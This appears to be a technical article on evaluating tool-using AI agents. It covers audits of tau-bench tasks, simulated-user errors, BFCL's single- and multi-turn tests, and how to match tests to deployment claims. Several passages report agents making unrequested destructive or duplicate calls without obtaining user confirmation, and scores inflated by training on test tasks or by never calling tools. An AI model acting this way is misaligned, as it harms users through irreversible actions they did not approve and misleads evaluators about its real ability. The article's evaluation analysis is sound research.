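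The simulated customer's instructions were also incomplete in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. One customer was supposed to pay with "the credit card" but had two cards on file, and the scorer accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers, expanded the instructions and released the result as tau-bench Verified. The table shows average scores over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
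|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 was last of the three on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. The original 6-point gap was too small to rank models on 50 tasks, but the new 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3 is harder to attribute to random variation. Part of the rise probably comes from the fuller instructions, which let the customer answer questions whose answers were previously left to chance.

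Faulty tasks can also make a method look better than it is. *SABER* tests a safeguard of the same name, which reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before each write call. The safeguard raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones.

Fixing a benchmark's defects doesn't always change how it ranks agents. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents in a computer's command line. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged.

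Kirgis and colleagues also checked tau-bench's 50 airline tasks and judged 25 to be faulty. Nine had a reference answer that broke the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. For instance, one tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changed only the price.

When they excluded these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the excluded tasks had a pass^5 of 1.6%. The evidence that these tasks were faulty is the list of specific errors, not the higher score, because removing any 25 tasks that almost no model could solve reliably would also have doubled the score. The team had begun by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, which is a good way to find wrong reference answers but can miss tasks that are too easy to pass.

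The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Both flagged 20, Kirgis and colleagues alone flagged five, and Cuadron and colleagues alone flagged four. Careful reviewers can evidently disagree about what a customer's instruction allows.

Language models can do a first pass of the audit but tend to flag too many tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty tasks by manual review. GPT-5 flagged 23 of them but also flagged 12 sound tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of them and nine sound tasks. A team that deleted every task GPT-5 flagged would be left with 15.

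### Inspect the simulated user

Simulated conversations add a source of error that single-call tests don't have, because the language model playing the user may make up a detail or ignore its instructions, and the resulting failure counts against the agent. In the dinner example, the assistant might sensibly ask which Ana the user means. If the simulated user has been told only that it wants to move a dinner, it may make up the answer "Ana Costa", and the assistant will then message the wrong person.

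Lu and colleagues measured how often this happens in ToolSandbox. They used GPT-4o as both user and agent, and annotated 1,032 conversations by hand.

| What the simulated user receives | Made something up | Failed to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The goal alone | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| The goal and limits on what it knows | 7.75% | 3.88% |
| The goal, the limits and example conversations | 6.97% | 0.77% |

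The limits specify which facts the simulated user has and lacks, and they include part of the expected result. Without these limits, the simulated user may be unable to judge whether the agent has finished or to answer a follow-up question. The example conversations show the simulated user how to behave, and the agent can't see them.

All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of the suite's 129 basic scenarios. If they do count scenarios, the number with invented details fell from 16 to 10 with the limits and then to 9 with the examples. That last drop of one scenario is weak evidence that the examples reduce invention. They seem to have done more to keep the user on its instructions, since the number of scenarios where it strayed fell from 5 to 1.

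An auditor can read failed conversations alongside the user's hidden instructions and mark where the user first departs from them. In the airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found a customer who confused the direction of a flight and another who cancelled a reservation instead of requesting a certificate as instructed. Some successful conversations are worth reading too, because a simulated user with access to part of the expected result could reveal it to the agent.

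The choice of model for the customer also limits comparisons between papers. tau-bench's designers used GPT-4, while Cuadron and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.

### Repeat the runs

Repeated runs help distinguish an unreliable agent from a faulty task. If a model passes a task in three of five attempts, the task is possible, but if every model fails it every time, the reference answer may be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. When a reference answer breaks the policy, the agents that follow the policy most carefully are the least likely to match that answer.

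Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy. Princeton's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports both for 13 agents on 26 airline tasks without known faults. An agent with 32.1% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.69, while one with 65.4% accuracy has 0.31. The less accurate agent is more consistent largely because it keeps failing the same tasks.

It also helps to repeat the test with a different program connecting the model to its tools. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, o4-mini with high reasoning effort scored 18.0% on the airline tasks with a general-purpose agent program. The project's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, reports 56.0% for the same model with a simpler tool-calling program. That gap is larger than most differences between models, so a ranking that mixes such programs is a poor way to compare the models.

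### Look for other valid end states

End-state scoring accepts any sequence of actions that leads to a result the designer allowed for. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the reference include every state that a successful attempt could reach, but the original tau-bench accepts exactly one end state per task.

Some tasks have more than one acceptable outcome. In one airline task, the customer books a new flight, and Cuadron and colleagues judged that a booking with no checked bags and a booking with three free ones were equally acceptable. The original scorer accepted only the booking with no checked bags, but the corrected task accepts both.

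Auditors can find such cases by comparing the final databases of failed attempts. If several capable models reach the same supposedly wrong state, a person should check whether the customer would have been satisfied with it.

Some corrections of this kind probably have no effect on scores. In another task, Cuadron and colleagues let the agent change the flights, the passenger and the bags in several different orders. If every order produces the same final database, the original scorer already accepted them all. They also deleted unnecessary searches from a reference answer, but searches don't change the database.

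Corrections can also change which tasks an empty agent passes. The correct answer to the task with the $150 certificate is now to change nothing, so an empty agent passes it. At least three other airline tasks are ones an empty agent used to pass and now fails. In one, the original reference answer had no calls, although the customer wanted to move a trip and had chosen a card to pay with. Anyone who corrects a benchmark should then run the empty agent again.

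### Whether tau-bench requires one sequence of calls

In tau-bench, an agent can make extra searches or recover from an error and still get full marks, as in Mei Davis's return. The benchmark stores each reference answer as a list of calls, but the scorer uses that list only to work out the reference database. One objection to tau-bench, made in favour of ToolSandbox's milestones, is that the agent must follow a single predetermined sequence of actions and can't correct itself. This is an understandable misreading of the stored list.

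Data from Cuadron and colleagues suggest that agents did not have to reproduce the reference sequence of calls to succeed. They compared the number of calls in each attempt with the number in a reference solution, for three models in both domains. Each extra or missing write call reduced the odds of success by between 55% and 96%, while each extra or missing read call reduced them by between 1% and 19%. If agents had to reproduce the reference sequence, an extra read call would have been as damaging as an extra write call.

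ToolSandbox is stricter than tau-bench in one respect about the steps an agent takes. In its text-message task, the agent loses credit if it doesn't search for the contact with the right arguments, even if it sends the correct message to the right number. tau-bench has no such requirement.

Parts of the objection are still valid. The original tau-bench accepts only one end state, so it fails agents that reach a different acceptable one. It also gives no partial credit for unfinished work. Agents can correct only the mistakes that the tools let them reverse. Yusuf Rossi's first exchange couldn't be undone. An agent that books the wrong flight and then cancels it may leave a cancelled booking that isn't in the reference database. Strict scoring is reasonable in such cases, since a real customer might also have to deal with the leftover booking.

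### Scores in late 2026

A score labelled "tau-bench" may come from any of three versions. The software company Future AGI counts more than 75 task fixes in tau3-bench and notes that the original repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date. Barres and colleagues at Sierra, which develops the benchmark, credit many of the fixes to Amazon's audit and to contributors including Anthropic.

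Current models do far better than the first ones tested. Sierra reported in 2026 that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of airline, retail and telecom tasks on a single attempt. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page lists a top telecom score of 95.3%. It also lists October 2026 results for Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, in the same table as earlier scores.

| Domain | Earlier score | Kolibri-1, October 2026 |
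|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 69.9% |
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 76.7% |
| Telecom | 34% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 94.7% |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 38.1% |

Telecom no longer separates the best models. With 114 tasks, the difference between 95.3% and 94.7% is less than one task. When GPT-4.1 played the telecom customer in 2025, it made a serious error in 6% of conversations. If current simulated customers are no better, some of the remaining failures may not be the agent's fault. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page marks the whole suite as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to be informative.

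Banking was harder. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts, and it reached only about 40% even when given the necessary documents. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, replaced telecom with banking in its index to separate the leading models better. In September, it replaced banking with a test of business workflows that has a private test set. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in the index's later version 5.0.1, none of them from the tau-bench family.

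Task corrections explain much of the airline gain. They raised GPT-5's score by 34 points without any change to the model, although they raised Qwen3's by only 9. A score above 80% would exceed the ceiling of about 70% that Cuadron and colleagues estimated for the original tasks, so it probably comes from corrected tasks, unless the model has learned to reproduce wrong answers.

Corrections explain less of the progress elsewhere. In retail, they added between 3 and 9 points, while the best scores have risen by about 20 since GPT-4o. In telecom, scores rose from 34% to about 95%. tau3-bench fixed some telecom tasks too, but a program had built the telecom tasks from parts with tested solutions, and neither Amazon's nor Princeton's audit covered them. Real differences between models also remain after correction. On the same 26 airline tasks cleaned by Princeton, 13 agents scored between 32.1%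 and 83.1%.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from training on similar environments. The original tasks have been public since 2024, and Zhao and colleagues trained models in this kind of environment before testing them on tau-bench and tau2-bench. At least one agent's example conversations included tasks from the test, and the Princeton project removed its results in December 2025. Kolibri-1's 57-point drop from telecom to banking is consistent with training on the older domains, but banking also requires the agent to search a large set of documents.

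Testing a model on new tasks that use the same tools and policies would help show whether it has learned to handle that kind of work or just the published tasks. If it scored 95% on the published telecom tasks and about the same on new ones of equal difficulty, it would have learned the kind of work. To find out whether the skill extends further, researchers would need to test the model with a different company's tools and rules.

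## Deciding when a single-call test is enough

Checking the scorers of newer benchmarks is slow. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) spent 89 hours of expert time on 496 attempts from four suites, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92. A reader can check a single-call item in about a minute, so a team has good reason to use single-call tests when they can support the claim it wants to make.

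Single-call tests isolate a skill that longer tasks also require. They cost little to run, give repeatable scores and show which argument in the call was wrong. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests of individual calls as the "diagnostic foundation" of tool-use evaluation.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is useful for examining these arguments because many models have scores for both single requests and long conversations. The Gorilla and APIBench team built it around single requests and added the long conversations later.

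### How the Berkeley leaderboard grew

The leaderboard was public by spring 2024. Its package page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists four versions, and Gorilla's announcements give exact dates for two of them.

| Version | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early 2024 | Single requests that call for one function, several or none |
| 2 | 20 August 2024 | Functions and requests contributed by companies and users |
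| 3 | 21 September 2024 | Conversations with several user messages and tools that keep state |
| 4 | 2025 | Web search, memory and sensitivity to prompt formats |

The single-request tests fall into five categories:

- **Simple:** the model gets one function and has to call it correctly.
- **Multiple:** it gets several functions and has to call the right one.
- **Parallel:** one request needs several calls.
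- **Parallel multiple:** one request needs several calls, and the model has to choose the functions from a longer list.
- **Irrelevance:** none of the functions fits, so the model should make no call.

The parallel categories need more than one call, but they are still open-loop, so no call can depend on the result of another.

The scorer uses syntax trees, as APIBench's did, to check the function, the arguments and their types. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the check allows differences in formatting and argument order but is strict about types. A number written as text would therefore fail. Patil and colleagues examined the structure of calls because running thousands of functions would have been impractical.

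Single-turn requests still made up most of the suite after the team added conversations. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) counts 4,423 items in version 3, of which 3,623 (82%) are single-turn.

### The conversations in version 3

Version 3 has 200 basic conversations set in eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Kovalenko and Redchych count 1,142 calls in the reference answers, an average of 5.7 per conversation. Each conversation appears in four forms, for a total of 800 items. One form is complete, one adds a lot of irrelevant data, one makes a function available only later, and one leaves a detail out of the user's message.

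After each user message, the scorer checks two things:

1. The state of the simulated services has to match the state that the reference calls produce.
2. Every result returned by the reference calls has to appear among the results the model has received so far.

The model passes a conversation only if it passes every turn. Extra calls don't affect the result if they leave the state correct. The scorer also can't check some of the state directly, such as the current folder, so it detects a move to the wrong folder only if a later call goes wrong because of it.

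The user's messages come from a fixed script, so the user can't answer questions. If the model asks for confirmation instead of making a call on a turn where the reference answer includes one, it fails the whole conversation. Kovalenko and Redchych found that 322 of the 734 turns in the complete conversations require an action that affects other people or can't be undone. None of the reference answers includes a request for the user to confirm such an action.

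When an item leaves out information the model needs, the model is supposed to ask for it. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scorer skips that turn, so a model that guesses gets the same mark there as one that asks. The benchmark's team had added a check for calls on these turns but removed it eight days later, preferring to test whether the model does the task once it has the information.

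Version 4 moved further from the original format. Its web search tests need an account with an outside search service, and their results can change as the web does. *Close the Loop* (2025) reports that technical problems produced a score of zero on every new item in version 4, and its researchers went back to version 3. A suite that only compares the text of calls has fewer parts that can break.

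### What isolating a call gains and loses

The UK government's collection of model tests includes a small part of BFCL. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks how likely it is to get exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The expected call is:

`calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`

The request contains all three values, and the model gets only one function. If the model writes `p=60`, a developer can see that it confused a percentage with a probability. In a failed conversation, the developer would have to find out which of several calls went wrong and whether an earlier result caused the mistake.

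Separate scores for each category can also reveal a problem that an average would obscure. In *Trajectory2Gym*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested MUA-RL-8B, a model trained on conversations like those in tau-bench. It got 94.5% of the simple calls right but none of the 100 parallel ones.

The cause of a zero score might not lie in the model, though. The open model gpt-oss-20b also scored zero on the parallel categories in the comparison with EngGPT2, an Italian model, and the researchers traced this to a known problem with gpt-oss-20b's response format.

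Single-turn tests can even measure the decision to ask a question, which version 3 doesn't score. Liu and Han found 223 requests that appear in the suite twice, once complete and once with something missing. They checked only whether the model tried to change anything on that turn, which it should do only when the request is complete. The score is the average of the two success rates, so a model that always tries to make a change gets 50%, as does one that never tries.

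By this measure, gpt-5.4 ranked first of seven models, with 80.7%, but the official scorer ranked it sixth on the same incomplete items, with 32.7%. The simpler test gave better evidence here than the long conversation because it measured the decision that mattered.

Testing a call in isolation misses difficulty that comes from an earlier step, such as finding the right event in the calendar. It may also penalize habits that are useful in longer tasks. Hu and colleagues trained five sizes of the open model Qwen3 on interactions with tools. All five improved on BFCL's conversations, but four lost between 6 and 13 points on simple requests contributed by users. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to gather information first, when the test required an immediate call.

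The irrelevance category also has a weakness, because a model can pass it by never calling a tool. In the EngGPT2 comparison, Minerva-7B scored 99.9% on this category and 0% on all the others. Its average across the four groups was 25.0%, slightly higher than that of two models that had written some correct calls. Similarly, in multi-turn testing, an agent that does nothing passes tau-bench's no-change tasks.

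### Cost and repeatability

A single-turn item needs one response from the model, but Kovalenko and Redchych needed 8,696 requests to run Claude Haiku 5.5 through the 800 conversations, or about 11 for each. Every request resends the conversation so far, so the model read about 68 tokens for each one it wrote.

Even so, the whole run cost only $2.75. The same test cost $51 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Kovalenko and Redchych estimate $193 for Claude Fable 5.1. A company choosing a model for its customers can easily afford this, so price is a weak reason to avoid a stateful test. Price matters more to a team that tests every small change or wants 20 attempts at each task.

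A stateful test takes more work to build than a single-call test. A developer testing a company's own functions can write single-call items from the function descriptions. A stateful test also needs a working copy of the service, suitable starting data and a way to judge the outcome.

Repeatability is a better argument for a single-call test, because comparing syntax trees always gives the same call the same mark. LiveMCPBench uses a language model as the judge, and when Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the evaluation of one setup on it 23 times, the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%.

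BFCL's conversations avoid that problem because a program scores them and a script plays the user, but the model's own responses can still vary. Kovalenko and Redchych compared pairs of runs under conditions that made no measurable difference to the scores, and found that between 22 and 147 of the 800 verdicts changed. A small difference can affect only one item in a single-call test, but it can affect everything after it in a long conversation.

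A repeatable score can still be wrong. If the reference call contains a mistake, the scorer will reject the right answer every time. Precision also doesn't make a single-call score evidence about longer tasks.

### Whether single-turn scores predict multi-turn scores

A model that can't write a valid call can't finish a task that needs several. In the EngGPT2 comparison, six models averaged less than 40% on single-turn requests, and none of them got more than 0.1% of the conversations right. A very low single-turn score is therefore a good reason to reject a model, once someone has checked that the software can read the model's calls.

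A high score is much less informative. The table shows some of Hu and colleagues' results, including figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro that they took from another paper. The single-turn column is the average of the two single-turn groups, including irrelevance. The multi-turn column covers only the complete conversations.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 85.5% | 69.0% |
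| LoopTool-8B | 85.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.9% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after training by Hu and colleagues | 81.3% | 62.0% |

Gemini and LoopTool are level on single requests but 34 points apart in conversations. Training raised Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score by 41 points while its single-turn score fell by almost 3. A team that tracked only the single-turn score would have concluded that the training had made the model slightly worse.

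Scores in the multi-turn column should be lower than those in the single-turn column because a conversation takes several correct calls, but the size of the drop varies between models. By the compounding formula, GPT-5.5's single-turn score predicts about 35% success on conversations with 5.7 calls, and the model did much better than that. Llama-3.1-8B's single-turn average in the EngGPT2 comparison was 77.8%, which predicts 24%, but the model got only 7.4% of the conversations right.

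The published scores also allow a rough check of whether the two rankings agree. A rank correlation of 1 means the two lists have the same order, and 0 means one order gives no information about the other.

| Results compared | Rows | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, all rows | 19 | 0.47 |
| Hu and colleagues, single-turn average above 80% | 15 | 0.11 |
| EngGPT2 comparison, all rows | 17 | 0.78 |
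| EngGPT2 comparison, single-turn average above 60% | 10 | 0.42 |

In both sets, the correlation is higher when the weakest models are included. Single-turn scores separate models that can barely call tools from capable ones, but they seem less useful for ranking the capable models.

These figures can't support much more than that. If the 15 rows were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. But they aren't, since ten of the 19 rows from Hu and colleagues are the same five Qwen3 models before and after training. The 15 single-turn averages also lie within 5 points of each other, so small errors could change their order.

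Leaving out one row, GPT-5 nano with its built-in format for tool calls, raises the correlation among the ten from 0.42 to 0.82. The EngGPT2 researchers also tested the model with the tools described in ordinary text. With text, it averaged 70% on single requests, compared with 66% for the built-in format, but its multi-turn score was 0.8%, compared with 37.0%. A single-turn test can therefore favour the setup that fails in conversation.

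In a more controlled comparison, *TIER* (2026) reports scores for models trained in the same way on three different datasets. Their single-turn scores were within a few points of each other, but on BFCL's conversations one model scored 39.1% and the others scored 24.1% and 21.2%.

The multi-turn scores are an imperfect standard too. When Liu and Han told gpt-5.4 to act without asking questions, its score rose 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but its ability to tell complete requests from incomplete ones did not detectably change. In about 55% of the conversations that went from fail to pass, the model had previously asked for something, received it, and failed a later turn by making no call.

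BFCL's conversations don't necessarily predict results on other stateful tests either. Hu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model and EnvFactory-8B, which is the same size, both got 68.0% of the complete conversations right. On tau2-bench, Hu and colleagues' model scored 74.2% and EnvFactory-8B scored 26.7%. A developer couldn't have predicted this difference from BFCL. Practice may explain much of it, since Hu and colleagues had built training tasks in customer-service environments like those in tau2-bench.

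### Single-call tests after 2023

Researchers have kept using single-call tests, often for sensible reasons. Inspect Evals, the UK collection, includes only BFCL's simplest executable category and describes it as a way to check models for problems with tool calling before more complex tasks. This use fits the evidence well, because a quick test can catch a broken setup before anyone wastes money on a long evaluation.

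*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* describes BFCL as the standard benchmark for how language models behave as agents, but tests tool use only on its single-turn parts. Those parts can show whether a model still writes valid calls after researchers have combined it with others, but testing whether it still works as an agent would require tasks where it has to use the results of its calls.

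Some conversational benchmarks from 2025 also replay conversations and grade each turn separately. Every model then faces the same situation, and researchers can measure a later skill even if the model makes an early mistake, but the scores have the same limits as ToolTalk's.

The single-call format leaves out tool errors, which are common in real work. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) logged 177,700 results that tools returned to agents on nine public benchmarks, and 24,510 of them, about one in seven, were errors. If errors were equally likely at every step, an agent making five calls would meet at least one about half the time.

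### Matching the test to the claim

Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend scoring the tool calls, the completion of the task and the check of its outcome separately. A team can apply the same idea when choosing a test, by deciding what it wants to claim and looking for the simplest test that could disprove that claim.

| Claim | Least test that can support it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes calls in the correct format | Single-call items for the functions it will use | The test uses the same software as the application |
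| It picks the right tool | Single-call items with the full list of tools, and others where no tool fits | The two kinds of item have separate scores |
| It asks when a detail is missing | Pairs of complete and incomplete requests | A model that always asks scores no better than chance |
| It finishes the task | Stateful tasks in which it works from its own results | An empty agent fails, and the model succeeds repeatedly |
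| It is safe to deploy | The same tasks, with a count of unrequested and irreversible changes, followed by a limited trial | The test covers the permissions it will have |

A team can start at the top and stop when it has tested the claim it needs. The first two tests may be enough for a program that turns a typed sentence into one search, which the user then reviews, but not for a program that can also book what it finds.

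A model that fails an early test usually doesn't need the later ones, but a model that passes always does. Where possible, the team should also test with its own tools, since a model that handles a public test's weather function may still misread an internal function with a vague description.

A high completion rate is not enough for the last row. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model trained for tool use, beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 on BFCL's conversations by 70.1% to 64.9%. When Kovalenko and Redchych counted every conversation with an unrequested destructive call or a duplicate write as a failure, Claude led by 59.1% to 53.6%.

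They also tested Claude Haiku 5.5 with a simulated user who could answer requests for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, it completed only six with the user's confirmation for every such call, and no other model in the study did better. A company that relies on the model to get confirmation before it deletes or pays for something should therefore require that confirmation in its own software, and test that the model can't bypass it.
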